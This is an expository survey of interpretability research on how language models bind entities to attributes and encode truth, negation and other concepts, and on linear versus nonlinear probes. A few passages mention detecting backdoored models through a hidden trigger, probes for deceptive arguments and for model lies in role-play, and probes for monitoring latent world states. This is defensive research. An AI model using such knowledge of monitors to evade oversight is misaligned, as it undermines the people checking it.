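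## How language models bind attributes to entities

Some facts in a text link two words. In "Alice lives in Paris, Bob lives in Rome", one linear probe may detect "Alice" and another "Paris", but neither will show who lives where. Researchers call the link between a name and its city "binding". Language models must represent it somehow, because they can answer "Where does Bob live?"

### A tag that two tokens share

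Suppose a network represents each name and each city with two numbers. The first is the content, which is +1 for Alice or Paris and −1 for Bob or Rome. The second is a tag, which is +1 for words in the text's first name-city pair and −1 for words in its second.

| Text | Vector at "Alice" | Vector at "Paris" | Alice in Paris? | Product of the tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice lives in Paris, Bob lives in Rome | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | yes | 1 |
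| Bob lives in Rome, Alice lives in Paris | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | yes | 1 |
| Alice lives in Rome, Bob lives in Paris | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | no | −1 |
| Bob lives in Paris, Alice lives in Rome | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | no | −1 |

The vector (1, 1) appears at "Alice" once when she lives in Paris and once when she doesn't, and so does (1, −1). Even a nonlinear probe on that token therefore can't beat chance, and the same holds for the token "Paris". The answer is an exclusive-or of the two tags, so a linear probe that receives both vectors can get at most three of the four cases right. This means there is no fixed "Alice–Paris" direction. Each tag is still a linear feature, and multiplying the two tags gives the right answer in all four cases.

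A dataset can hide all this if it always lists the entities in the same order. If Alice always comes before Bob, a linear probe at "Paris" classifies every text correctly by detecting whether Paris is in the first pair, but it would misclassify every text in which Bob comes first.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, tested whether language models use such tags, which they call binding IDs. Their main task states that one person lives in the capital city of France and another in the capital city of Thailand, then asks which city one of them lives in. According to their hypothesis, the activations at the $k$-th name $e$ and the $k$-th country $a$ are sums of a content vector and a tag:

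$$f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

The model answers with the country whose tag matches the tag of the name in the question. The two tags in a pair, $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$, can be different vectors, as long as the model can match them.

In swap experiments on LLaMA-30b, they copied the activations for a country, at every layer, from one text into the same place in another. If those activations hold only the country and its tag, the model should now assign the new country to the old name, and it did. When they replaced the activations for both the name and the country, the model answered a question about the new name with the new country, but gave all the candidates roughly equal probabilities when the question was about the old name.

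They also changed the positions that the attention heads assign to the tokens, without changing the activations. Swapping the positions of the two names made almost no difference to the answers. Swapping the countries' positions had a small effect, which seemed to come from a general preference for later words. The tag is therefore not simply the token's place in the text.

The mean-shift experiment changes only the tags. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations at the second country over many texts and subtracted the average at the first. The content vectors cancel out, leaving the difference between the tags, $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$ (the pairs are numbered from 0). Adding this difference to the first country's activations and subtracting it from the second's swaps their tags. In the toy example, this would change Paris's tag from 1 to −1 and Rome's from −1 to 1, so Alice would match Rome.

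The table shows the share of answers that were correct according to the original text, after calibrating to remove the model's general preference for some answers.

| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Between the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Between the names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Guessing would give 0.5, so a score near zero means the model almost always gave the other person's city. Swapping both sets of tags made the pairs match again and restored accuracy. With random vectors of the same length, accuracy stayed at 0.97 or higher.

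The tags also work outside the task that produced them. Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags in texts with three pairs, which reduced accuracy to about chance (0.33), and then added tags estimated from other tasks. Accuracy rose to 0.87 with tags from sentences that list all the names before all the countries, 0.80 with tags from sentences about favourite foods, and 0.71 with tags from coloured shapes, compared with 0.88 with the task's own tags. The mean shifts worked more reliably in larger LLaMA and Pythia models than in smaller ones.

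### The order of the pairs as a direction

Feng and Steinhardt could estimate differences between tags but did not isolate the directions the tags lie in. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found one such direction with principal component analysis. They used texts that described seven objects in seven boxes ("The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M, …") and ended with a phrase like "Box Z contains the". They collected the activations at the box's letter in that last phrase. At layer 8 of Llama-2-7B, the boxes lay along a leading component in the order they first appeared in the text.

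They then moved the activation of the first box along this component in equal steps. In one text, the objects were, in order, coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. The model's answer for the first box changed from coffee to stone, map, map, string, watch and meat, so only the third of the six steps gave the wrong object. Across many texts, moving by three steps made the fourth object the most common answer.

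A linear regression could therefore read a box's order number from a single token. That number does not identify the box's contents, so a probe for "coffee" on the same token at that layer might find nothing, even though the model was about to use the number to look up the coffee.

The tag that links an entity to its attributes probably uses more than one direction. If it were only an order number stored along a single direction, the product of two such numbers would not be highest where they match. The same would be true of character counts and line widths in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

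### A grid of entities and relations

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied passages that give more than one fact about each person. For example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. They gave each city an entity number and a relation number. Berlin gets (2, 2) because Jose is the second person and residence is the second relation.

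At layer 15 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a linear method predicted both numbers almost perfectly from the activations at the cities, using only two to five directions. Plotted along the two leading directions, the cities formed a grid with one cell for each combination of person and relation.

The good fit alone is modest evidence for the grid. The passages introduced people and relations in a controlled order, so a model that only counted the cities it had passed would hold much of the same information. The paper uses varied templates and paraphrases to limit this problem. Its interventions test the separate question of whether the model uses the grid at all.

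The researchers asked questions like "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", which never name the relation. The model has to take the relation number from the example and the entity number from "Jose". When the researchers moved a city's activation around the plane, the city's score as an answer was highest within its own cell and fell off smoothly outside it. Shifting the example city's relation number lowered the original answer's score and raised the score of the answer in the new cell. Disturbing the activations within the plane reduced accuracy substantially, while doing so along random directions had little or no effect.

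The token "Berlin" can encode "second person, second relation" linearly, but turning this into "Jose lives in Berlin" still requires comparing it with the tokens that introduced Jose and the relation.

### Three ways to retrieve an answer

Most of the evidence for binding by order comes from short lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 groups and found that order is only part of the account. They compared pairs of prompts like these:

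- Original: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Source: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They copied the activation vector at the last token of the source prompt into the original prompt, at the layer just before the model retrieves its answer. The new answer reveals what kind of information the vector carried:

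| Information in the copied vector | Predicted answer in the original text |
|---|---|
| The position of the queried pair (second) | jam |
| The word in the question ("Ann") | ale |
| A pointer to the answer's own token ("pie") | pie |
| None of these | tea |

The paper calls these mechanisms positional, lexical and reflexive. Transformers sometimes need the reflexive one because a token can't attend to later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", "Tim" comes before "tea", so the model can't store what Tim loves at the "Tim" token. It therefore can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name marked with "tea", and first has to fetch a pointer to "Tim".

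In Gemma-2-2B with 20 groups, position almost alone determined the answer when the copied vector pointed to the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the others came from groups near the indicated position. The model relied more on the lexical and reflexive mechanisms there, and which of the two mattered more depended on whether the answer came last or first in its group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same general pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

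They summarised the mixture in a formula for the score of the $i$-th group:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_R].$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three mechanisms point to. The positional mechanism contributes a bell curve, whose width $\sigma$ depends on $i_P$ and is greatest in the middle of the list. The other two each contribute a single spike, whose weight also depends on the group.

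They fitted the formula to Gemma-2-2B's answers and measured how closely its predicted probabilities matched the model's, on a scale where 1 means identical. The full formula averaged 0.95. A formula that put all the probability on the indicated position averaged 0.44, which is worse than assigning every group the same probability (0.50). When the answer came first in its group, removing the reflexive term lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.69, while removing the lexical term lowered it by only 0.01. When the answer came last, removing the lexical term lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.75.

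The right label for a probe may therefore change along the list. A probe for order could do well at both ends of a long list and poorly in the middle, where the model uses the words themselves instead.

The lexical mechanism also limits what the toy example shows, because it can work only if the token "ale" carries something about "Ann", and then a probe on that one token might read the pair. But in Feng and Steinhardt's swap experiment, the model used a country from another text, where it had belonged to a different person. The tag was enough with two pairs, but with 20 the order becomes unreliable and the model depends more on the names.

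### Tags in networks trained from scratch

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on sequences structured like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct next word is "tall". The sequences used arbitrary tokens in new pairings, so no token predicted the answer by itself.

To look for binding IDs, researchers averaged the activations at the final token separately for questions about the first and the second pair, then swapped the two averages. The flip rate, which is the share of cases in which the network then gave the other pair's attribute, reached 100% in a transformer with the GPT-2-small architecture, on tokens not used to compute the averages.

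The flip rate depended heavily on the training data. It was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and nearly 100% with larger vocabularies. In another comparison, it fell from 100% when any token could serve as an entity or an attribute to 44% when each token had only one of these roles in training. Names in ordinary text rarely serve as attributes, so it isn't obvious how this result applies to pretrained models, which do have binding IDs.

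More surprisingly, a network without any attention also had a flip rate of 100%. Li and Webb conclude that diverse data matter more than architecture. But the test may be too easy to support the full binding-ID account. With two pairs in fixed places, a network that only encodes at the final token which pair the question is about would flip just as reliably, with no tags on the earlier tokens. The network without attention has no separate activation vector for each token, and Li and Webb do not establish how it solves the task.

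In the transformer they analyzed, two attention heads in the first layer bring the position of the queried pair to the final token, and heads in several later layers use that position to fetch the attribute.

### Propositional probes

If binding is a match between two tokens, a probe can test for the match directly. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) introduces a method that extracts statements such as "Greg works as a nurse" from the activations of Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions.

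Linear probes first check each token in the text for names, countries, occupations and foods. Each possible value has one direction, the average activation for that value minus the average over all values of the same kind. If no value scores above a threshold, the probe assigns no value to that token.

The method then has to decide which name goes with each attribute. For a name with activation vector $z_n$ and an attribute with activation vector $z_a$, it computes a score of the form

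$$z_n^\top H z_a,$$

and chooses the name with the highest score. This is a bilinear probe, with the same form as an attention score. The matrix $H$ should respond only to the tags, giving a high score if they match and a low one if they don't.

Feng and colleagues could have fitted $H$ to labelled examples, but it would then have covered only the tags in the training texts. They derived it from the model's own behaviour instead:

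1. They took a text with two pairs and moved each pair's tags to the midpoint between them, so that the model could only guess between the two answers.
2. They added a small vector $x$ to one name and subtracted it from the other, and did the same with a vector $y$ for the attributes.
3. They measured $F(x, y)$, the average probability of the correct answer. It starts at 0.5 and rises if $x$ and $y$ work as matching tags.
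4. They computed the second derivative $\nabla_x \nabla_y F$, which shows how strongly each combination of directions restores the binding, and used it as $H$.

This avoids the main weakness of the agreement probe on Pythia, which was that the probe could compare two words the model had never processed together. $H$ comes from changes in Tulu's answers, so it reflects a comparison that affects what the model does.

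The training texts were simple templates about two people, each with a country, an occupation and a food. Feng and colleagues tested the method on short stories with the same content and on Spanish translations of those stories. The decoded statements were nearly as accurate as those obtained by prompting the model with questions, within 10% on the Jaccard index. This index is the number of statements in both the decoded and true sets divided by the number in either.

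The method was most useful when the model answered wrongly. Feng and colleagues provoked errors with misleading instructions in the prompt, a hidden trigger trained into the model, and questions that brought out gender bias. In all three settings, the decoded statements were more faithful to the text than the model's answers. A probe trained only to predict the answer from the last token could easily have missed that the model had represented the correct pairs.

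The method has two limitations that matter for a null result. It always assigns an attribute to whichever name scores highest, even if the attribute belongs to nobody. It also infers the relation from the type of attribute, so any country counts as a place of residence, even if the text mentions it for another reason.

### When one token is enough

A question can make the answer readable at a single token. In Gemma-2-2B, the last token of the prompt collects information about the queried pair in layers 16 to 18, and the answer appears there soon after. Gur-Arieh and colleagues located the change by copying the last token's vector from a prompt whose answer, "cod", did not occur in the original text. When they copied the vector from just before retrieval, the model did not answer "cod", so the vector held a pointer whose target was missing from the original text. When they copied it from one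 layer later, the model answered "cod". From that layer on, the last token holds the answer itself, and a linear probe should be able to find it, since the model's linear output layer eventually has to.

Li and Webb used linear probes to track a similar change in a network that has to continue a pattern. An example such as "dog cat dog" or "dog cat cat" sets the rule, and the network must complete a new two-token sequence in the same way. The researchers trained probes at the final token to identify the correct completion under one rule and tested them under the other. Up to layer 4 of 12, the probes got every test wrong, because they had learned each token's role in the pattern and the other rule requires the opposite role. From layer 7 onwards, the probes got every test right.

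In some texts, a model can store a whole pair at one token before it reaches the question. Feng and Steinhardt found this in multiple-choice prompts that listed the options first, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive". When they replaced the activations at the end of each option with those from a prompt with the letters swapped, the model's answers swapped almost completely. The words at those tokens were the same in both prompts, so the activations must have included the letter as well as the option. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding. They did not train probes on these tokens, but a probe for the pair would at least have had activations containing information about both parts.

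When the text doesn't end with a question, the last token is a poor place to look for every entity-attribute pair. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-70B to read the contents of all the boxes in a story from its final token, after objects had moved between them. The probes did badly at every layer. A probe that labels every object absent can score too well on this task, but that bias can't explain the low scores. The paper concludes that the model doesn't consistently keep the overall state in one activation vector. This doesn't show that the information is missing, since the model could store the contents at earlier tokens and retrieve those of a particular box only when a question requires them.

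The token a probe reads can determine its result in advance. In "Alice lives in Paris", a probe at "Alice" cannot recover where she lives, because the model has not yet processed the city. At "Paris", whether a probe can recover Alice's name depends on whether the model has copied the name there or only added a tag. If it has only added a tag, neither a linear probe nor a more complex one can recover the name from that token. A linear probe for the pair's order number may still succeed there, and so may a bilinear probe that reads both tokens.

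## Concepts spread over several directions or components

A network can spread a concept over many neurons of one activation vector, or over several attention heads, layers or tokens. A linear probe that reads the whole vector can still detect a concept spread over its neurons, but a probe that receives only one head, layer or token may miss a concept spread over several. A network can also use more than one direction for a concept, and a probe trained on too narrow a range of texts may then find a direction that fails on other texts, as has happened with probes for truth.

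### Many weak neurons

Suppose 1,000 neurons vary independently, and each is on average 0.1 standard deviations more active when a concept is present. With a cut-off halfway between the two averages, a probe that adds up $n$ of these neurons has an accuracy of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.1\sqrt{n}}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $x$ standard deviations. One neuron gives 52%, barely better than guessing, but all 1,000 together give 94%.

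The probe also has to learn its weights. If it uses the difference between the average of 100 examples with the concept and the average of 100 without as its weights, its accuracy is only about 82%. With 1,000 examples of each kind, its accuracy is about 93%.

Real concepts can be more concentrated than this. *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025) found that a classifier using the whole embedding detected negation with 97.5% accuracy, and that the 26 most informative dimensions were enough to reach 95% of that score.

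### Signals split between heads, layers and tokens

If the 1,000 neurons belonged to ten heads with 100 neurons each, a probe on any one head would reach only 69% accuracy, so a weak result from one head is weak evidence about the whole layer. Real models can spread a concept across heads in this way. Several heads jointly build the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) traced GPT-2's sensitivity to negation to several heads in layers 4 to 6.

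The residual stream sums the heads' outputs, so a probe on it usually avoids this problem. But it also contains much unrelated information, which can make a concept harder to find. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, compared pairs of true and false sentences in 14 small models and took the direction along which the pairs differed most. In every model, at the best layer, this direction separated true from false better in the attention step's output than in the residual stream. For Gemma-2-2B, the AUROC was 0.895 in the attention output and 0.776 in the residual stream. A full linear probe on the residual stream reached 0.875, so most of the shortfall came from using a single direction chosen this way.

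Combining layers made little difference in three tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B. A classifier with access to all layers scored between 0.015 lower and 0.019 higher than one using only the best single layer.

### Truth and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann later found that the network failed on negated statements, such as "Paris is not in Japan". Its training data contained only affirmative statements.

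Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. They collected true and false statements on six topics: the locations of cities, Spanish vocabulary, chemical symbols, classes of animals, the home countries of inventors, and assorted scientific facts. Each topic had between 164 and 1,496 statements, and each statement had a version with "not". They recorded the activation vector at the final token in layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and approximated it as

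$$\mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average for statements of that kind, $\tau$ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector $t_G$ is a general truth direction, and $t_P$ is a direction whose meaning depends on whether the statement is negated.

| Statement | $\tau$ | $p$ | $\tau p$ | Activation vector minus $\mu$ |
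|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 | $t_G + t_P$ |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −1 | $-t_G - t_P$ |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 | $-t_G + t_P$ |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −1 | $t_G - t_P$ |

The product $\tau p$ is +1 whenever the statement would be true without "not". It is an exclusive-or of truth and negation, and it is stored linearly, like the exclusive-ors Marks found.

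A probe trained only on affirmative statements therefore relies on both directions, and on negated statements they work against each other, as in Marks's case. If $t_P$ is the stronger of the two, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels out $t_P$ and leaves $t_G$.

Along $t_G$, true and false statements separated with an AUROC of 0.98, whether affirmative or negated. On topics left out of the training data, $t_P$ had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. Bürger and colleagues found similar pairs of directions in versions of Gemma, LLaMA 2 and Mistral. Adding statements in German or statements joined by "and" or "or" did not reveal a third prominent direction, but the paper claims only that truth is "at least" two-dimensional.

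A linear probe can read truth from a single direction, even though the description uses two. Ordinary logistic regression, trained on affirmative and negated statements, classified statements on unseen topics with 94.6% accuracy. The paper's own method, which also adjusts its cut-off for negation, scored 93.9%. It did better than logistic regression on 104 role-playing replies in which the model had either lied or told the truth, scoring 94% against 79%.

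### The two directions at different layers

Vicidomini found the same reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction learned from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction scored 0.954 on the negated ones. On an equal mixture of both, the affirmative direction would score about 0.5 and look like a null result.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and their results change how that analysis should be interpreted. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. But their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, and they generalised well only in the middle layers.

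The strengths of the two directions fit this pattern. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. In later layers, $t_G$ dominated and $t_P$ weakened. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a stage in the model's processing rather than a lasting representation of truth.

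Plausibly, the early layers represent that Paris and France belong together, and later layers apply the "not". *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) supports a similar account of how Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its interventions suggest that the models check whether two sentences describe the same event, check whether their polarities agree, and combine the two signals.

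Models also respond to a direction for negation itself, which is distinct from $t_P$. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) extracted such a direction from English sentences and used it in four languages. Adding it introduced a negation in 48% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and language, and removing it cancelled a negation in 77% to 99% of cases.

### Counting directions by removing them

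Iterative nullspace projection, which *Null It Out* (2020) introduced to remove information such as a person's gender, can also serve as a way to count a concept's directions:

1. Train a linear probe and take its weights $w$.
2. Remove that direction from every activation vector, replacing $h$ with $h - \frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w$.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until a probe does no better than chance.

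The number of directions is often large. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had models argue for right and wrong answers to questions, then trained probes to identify the deceptive arguments. They report about 20 deception directions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in a 14-billion-parameter one.

In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, Malik and ElSherief (2026) applied the procedure to six personas, such as an assistant that uses emoji or answers only in Chinese. They gave two models mathematics problems with and without a persona instruction and averaged the activations over all input tokens. At layer 20, the procedure found 18 to 23 directions per persona in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 26 to 36 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Because the averages included the instruction's tokens, some of these directions may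 reflect its wording.

To test whether the subspaces affected the output, they multiplied the persona part of the activations by factors from −2 to 2 and measured how strongly the persona showed in the output. They then repeated the extraction in Llama with a small neural network in place of the linear probe. Both methods gave a similar range of control, except that the neural network version amplified the Chinese persona by about 50% more. They compared only the effects on the output, so the experiment doesn't show whether a more expressive probe would find a different number of directions.

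In another of their tests, small neural networks did outperform linear probes. After they removed all the directions from Llama's activations, linear probes identified the personas with 49% to 55% accuracy, close to chance, while small neural networks still reached 63% to 77%. The remaining signal might be a nonlinear encoding of the persona, but it could also be something simpler, such as one group of activations being more widely scattered than the other.

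### Why the count can be too high

Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, prove that the count can change even when the information stays the same. Suppose a network holds a concept $S$ and an unrelated quantity $N$, both normally distributed. If it stores them as $(S, N)$, removing one direction removes the concept, so the count is one. If it stores them as $(S+N,\ N)$, a probe with weights (1, −1) still recovers $S$ exactly. But removing that direction leaves a multiple of $S+2N$, from which a second probe can predict the sign of $S$ with 65% accuracy, so the count rises to two.

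The concept still needs only one direction. Replacing the first coordinate with the second turns the vector into $(N, N)$, which removes $S$ in one step. In a simulation, the procedure stopped after one step in all 20 runs when the coordinates were unmixed, and took at least two steps in all 20 runs for every mixture Jin and colleagues tried. The coordinates a network ends up with are partly arbitrary, as Lee and Kondor argued, so the number of steps is partly arbitrary too.

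Imperfect probes inflate the number of directions removed further. In the 1,000-neuron example, one direction carries the whole concept, but if a researcher removed the direction estimated from 200 examples, an ideal new probe could still reach 90% accuracy. *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (2024) also found that the procedure needed more steps on BERT's activations as the dataset grew. Even with unlimited data, the procedure may remove more directions than necessary, as *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) proves for linear regression.

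Later probes may also find something other than the concept. After Bürger and colleagues removed both $t_G$ and $t_P$, a linear probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but the new direction failed on other topics. The probe had probably picked up a feature specific to cities, which would have been counted as another dimension of truth. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) found a related problem in BERT, where removing the distinctions between types of verb also made verbs harder to distinguish from other words.

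Finding many directions is therefore weak evidence that a concept spans many dimensions, and no evidence that it is encoded nonlinearly, because a linear probe found every one of them.

### More varied data or a richer probe

The classifier that failed on negated statements was already a neural network, so it did not fail for lack of expressive power. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined this more systematically by training three kinds of linear probe and a small neural network on affirmative statements, then testing them on negated statements about the same topics.

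The probes performed no better than chance on any of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, but they beat chance on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. From Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards, the four kinds of probe differed negligibly. Bao and colleagues attribute the improvement to the models' greater ability. The choice of layer may also have contributed. They probed one layer per model, and in Llama-3.1-8B that layer was close to where $t_G$ and $t_P$ are equally strong.

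When Bürger and colleagues added negated statements to the training data, their linear probe could classify them and also did better on statements with "and" and "or". Similarly, Poulis and colleagues cite an earlier finding that truth probes generalise better after training on more than 40 varied datasets.

Their own experiments include another failure of this kind. Some statements said how many cities in a list belong to a certain country. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, which is nearly a null result. A linear probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the information was encoded linearly.

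More varied data can help only if a single direction works for all the texts. If a layer contained $t_P$ but no $t_G$, no linear probe could classify both affirmative and negated statements. A quadratic probe could do so by multiplying $\tau p$ by $p$, provided the layer also encoded whether the statement contained "not".

Matching the training data to the test data does not always work either. A linear probe trained and tested on equations with three arithmetic operations reached only 0.59 at layer 25 when the prompt asked whether the equation was correct. Llama may not have computed the answer by that layer, or it may have stored the answer in a form or at a token that the probe could not read.

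## How many known concepts need more than a linear probe

Several studies have trained linear and richer probes on the same lists of concepts. The richer probes seldom did much better, and most of the exceptions have explanations other than a nonlinear encoding. But we can't infer from these studies what share of a model's concepts is encoded nonlinearly, because researchers can only probe for concepts they have thought of and can label.

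### Five kinds of probe on 113 datasets

The comparison with the most concepts is in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which uses 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. The labels include whether a historical figure was a politician, whether a headline made the front page, whether a tweet was happy, whether a piece of code was in Python and whether one sentence followed from another.

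Their main question was whether probes work better on the features of a sparse autoencoder than on the activations themselves (they did not, on the whole). To answer it fairly, they needed good ordinary probes for comparison, so they trained five kinds on the activation vector at each text's last token in Gemma-2-9B:

- logistic regression
- PCA regression, which is logistic regression on the leading principal components
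- nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the training examples with the most similar activations
- boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees
- neural networks with one to three small hidden layers

Each probe had up to 1,024 training examples and a choice of ten settings. At layer 20, where these probes did best, logistic regression most often had the highest test AUROC.

That is weaker evidence for linear encodings than it may seem. With five methods, one can win most often while winning on little more than a fifth of the datasets. PCA regression is also linear, so its wins don't count against linear encodings. Kantamneni and colleagues report no margins between logistic regression and the nonlinear methods. Some wins may also be due to chance. The smallest test sets had only about 100 examples, and at that size an AUROC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.03.

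The small training sets also favoured the linear probes. Gemma-2-9B's activation vectors have 3,584 numbers, so a neural network's first hidden layer of 64 neurons has about 229,000 weights, over 200 for every training example. Such a network could easily miss a concept encoded as the exclusive-or of two faint directions. The comparison is therefore a poor test of whether nonlinear encodings exist, though it is a good guide to which probe to use with a thousand examples.

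### Gains from reading every token

Kantamneni and colleagues also tried an attention-pooled probe, which reads all the tokens in a text. Its score is

$$\sum_t \alpha_t\,(v\cdot h_t),\qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{q\cdot h_t}}{\sum_s e^{q\cdot h_s}}.$$

The weights $v$ act as an ordinary linear probe on each token's activation vector $h_t$, and the weights $q$ determine how much each token counts. The whole probe is nonlinear, but it can outperform a last-token probe simply because the concept is linearly readable at another token.

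Their results for 46 of the datasets allow a direct comparison with logistic regression at the last token. The attention-pooled probe scored higher on 18 datasets, lower on 21 and the same on seven. Its average gain was only about 0.006 AUROC. On five datasets it gained at least 0.03:

| Label | Last token | Attention-pooled | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York place is in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.872 | 0.092 |
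| Text is hate speech | 0.722 | 0.812 | 0.090 |
| Tweet is sad | 0.710 | 0.777 | 0.067 |
| Tweet is happy | 0.787 | 0.851 | 0.064 |
| Medical text is about digestive diseases | 0.618 | 0.655 | 0.037 |

In all five cases, the evidence can appear anywhere in the text. An insult may come at the start of a post, and the entry "Inwood basketball courts" begins with the name of the neighbourhood. So the gains probably come from reading more informative tokens, although the comparison doesn't prove it. Most other place labels didn't need attention pooling. On whether a place is in Texas, the last-token probe scored 0.997 and the attention-pooled probe 0.995.

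The last-token probe also did fairly well on some labels that compare two pieces of text. Its AUROC was 0.891 for whether two sentences are paraphrases and 0.926 for whether a sentence answers a question. The model has evidently gathered much of the relevant information at the last token.

A high score does not always show that the model encodes the labelled concept. The last-token probe scored 0.975 on a dataset of texts written by people and by ChatGPT, but the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often ended in a space. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran this probe on other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation.

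Low scores can be misleading too. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the majority vote of three large language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels. If the majority vote is right, even a perfect probe for grammaticality would score badly against those labels.

### Word identity in 25 models

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) studied only two properties of words, but in six languages and 25 models, from BERT Base (110 million parameters) to Llama 3.1 8B. One property was the word's lexeme, or base form, which is "walk" for both "walks" and "walked". The other was its inflection, such as plural or past tense. Li and Subramani trained a linear probe and a neural network with 64 hidden neurons at each layer.

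The linear probe predicted English inflections with 90% to 100% accuracy at nearly every layer, and the neural network's results followed the same pattern. For lexemes, the linear probe's accuracy started between 80% and 100% in English and fell in deeper layers. In Turkish it fell from 95% to 25%, averaged across models. The neural network was slightly more accurate than the linear probe at most depths.

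Li and Subramani's accuracy figures give little support to their conclusion that word identity becomes increasingly nonlinear in deeper layers. Both the linear probe and the neural network probe lose accuracy in those layers. If the models had only changed word identity into a form that the neural network probe could read, that probe's accuracy should have stayed high. The models may discard word identity as they shift to predicting the next word, or they may store it in a form that neither probe can read.

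The neural network was also less selective than the linear probe for both properties. Li and Subramani take this as a sign that some of its extra accuracy on lexemes came from memorisation. But random control labels are a poor test for lexemes, because a probe that recognises the word "walked" can predict its lexeme and its random label equally well, and selectivity was indeed close to zero for both probes. A probe that was better at reading word identity would do better on both sets of labels.

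The control is more informative for inflections, because thousands of words share the label "past tense". There, selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6.

### Seventeen concepts and a threshold

*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) sets an explicit threshold for calling a concept nonlinear. The study, by a single independent researcher, mainly compares ways of combining the activation vectors of a passage's tokens into one vector. It covers 17 concepts, including academic tone, toxicity, hedging and expressions of cause, in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Most concepts had about 1,400 training passages of 300 to 500 tokens.

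Before the main comparison, Agarwal averaged all the token vectors in each passage and trained logistic regression and a small neural network on the averages. A concept counted as nonlinear if the neural network's AUROC was at least 0.03 higher. Six concepts met this threshold in Llama and Gemma: legal formality, frustration, sentiment in film reviews, toxicity, deference and density of negation. Agarwal reports five for Mistral in the main text, because the gap for sentiment was only 0.027, but writes in an appendix that Mistral passed the linearity test on all six.

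Six out of 17 is 35%, by far the highest share in any of these comparisons, but the list of six contradicts another list in the same paper. Legal formality and density of negation are among the six concepts on which the neural network supposedly beat logistic regression by at least 0.03, but they are also among five on which it supposedly did worse, by between 0.008 and 0.18. Without those two concepts, four remain, or 24%.

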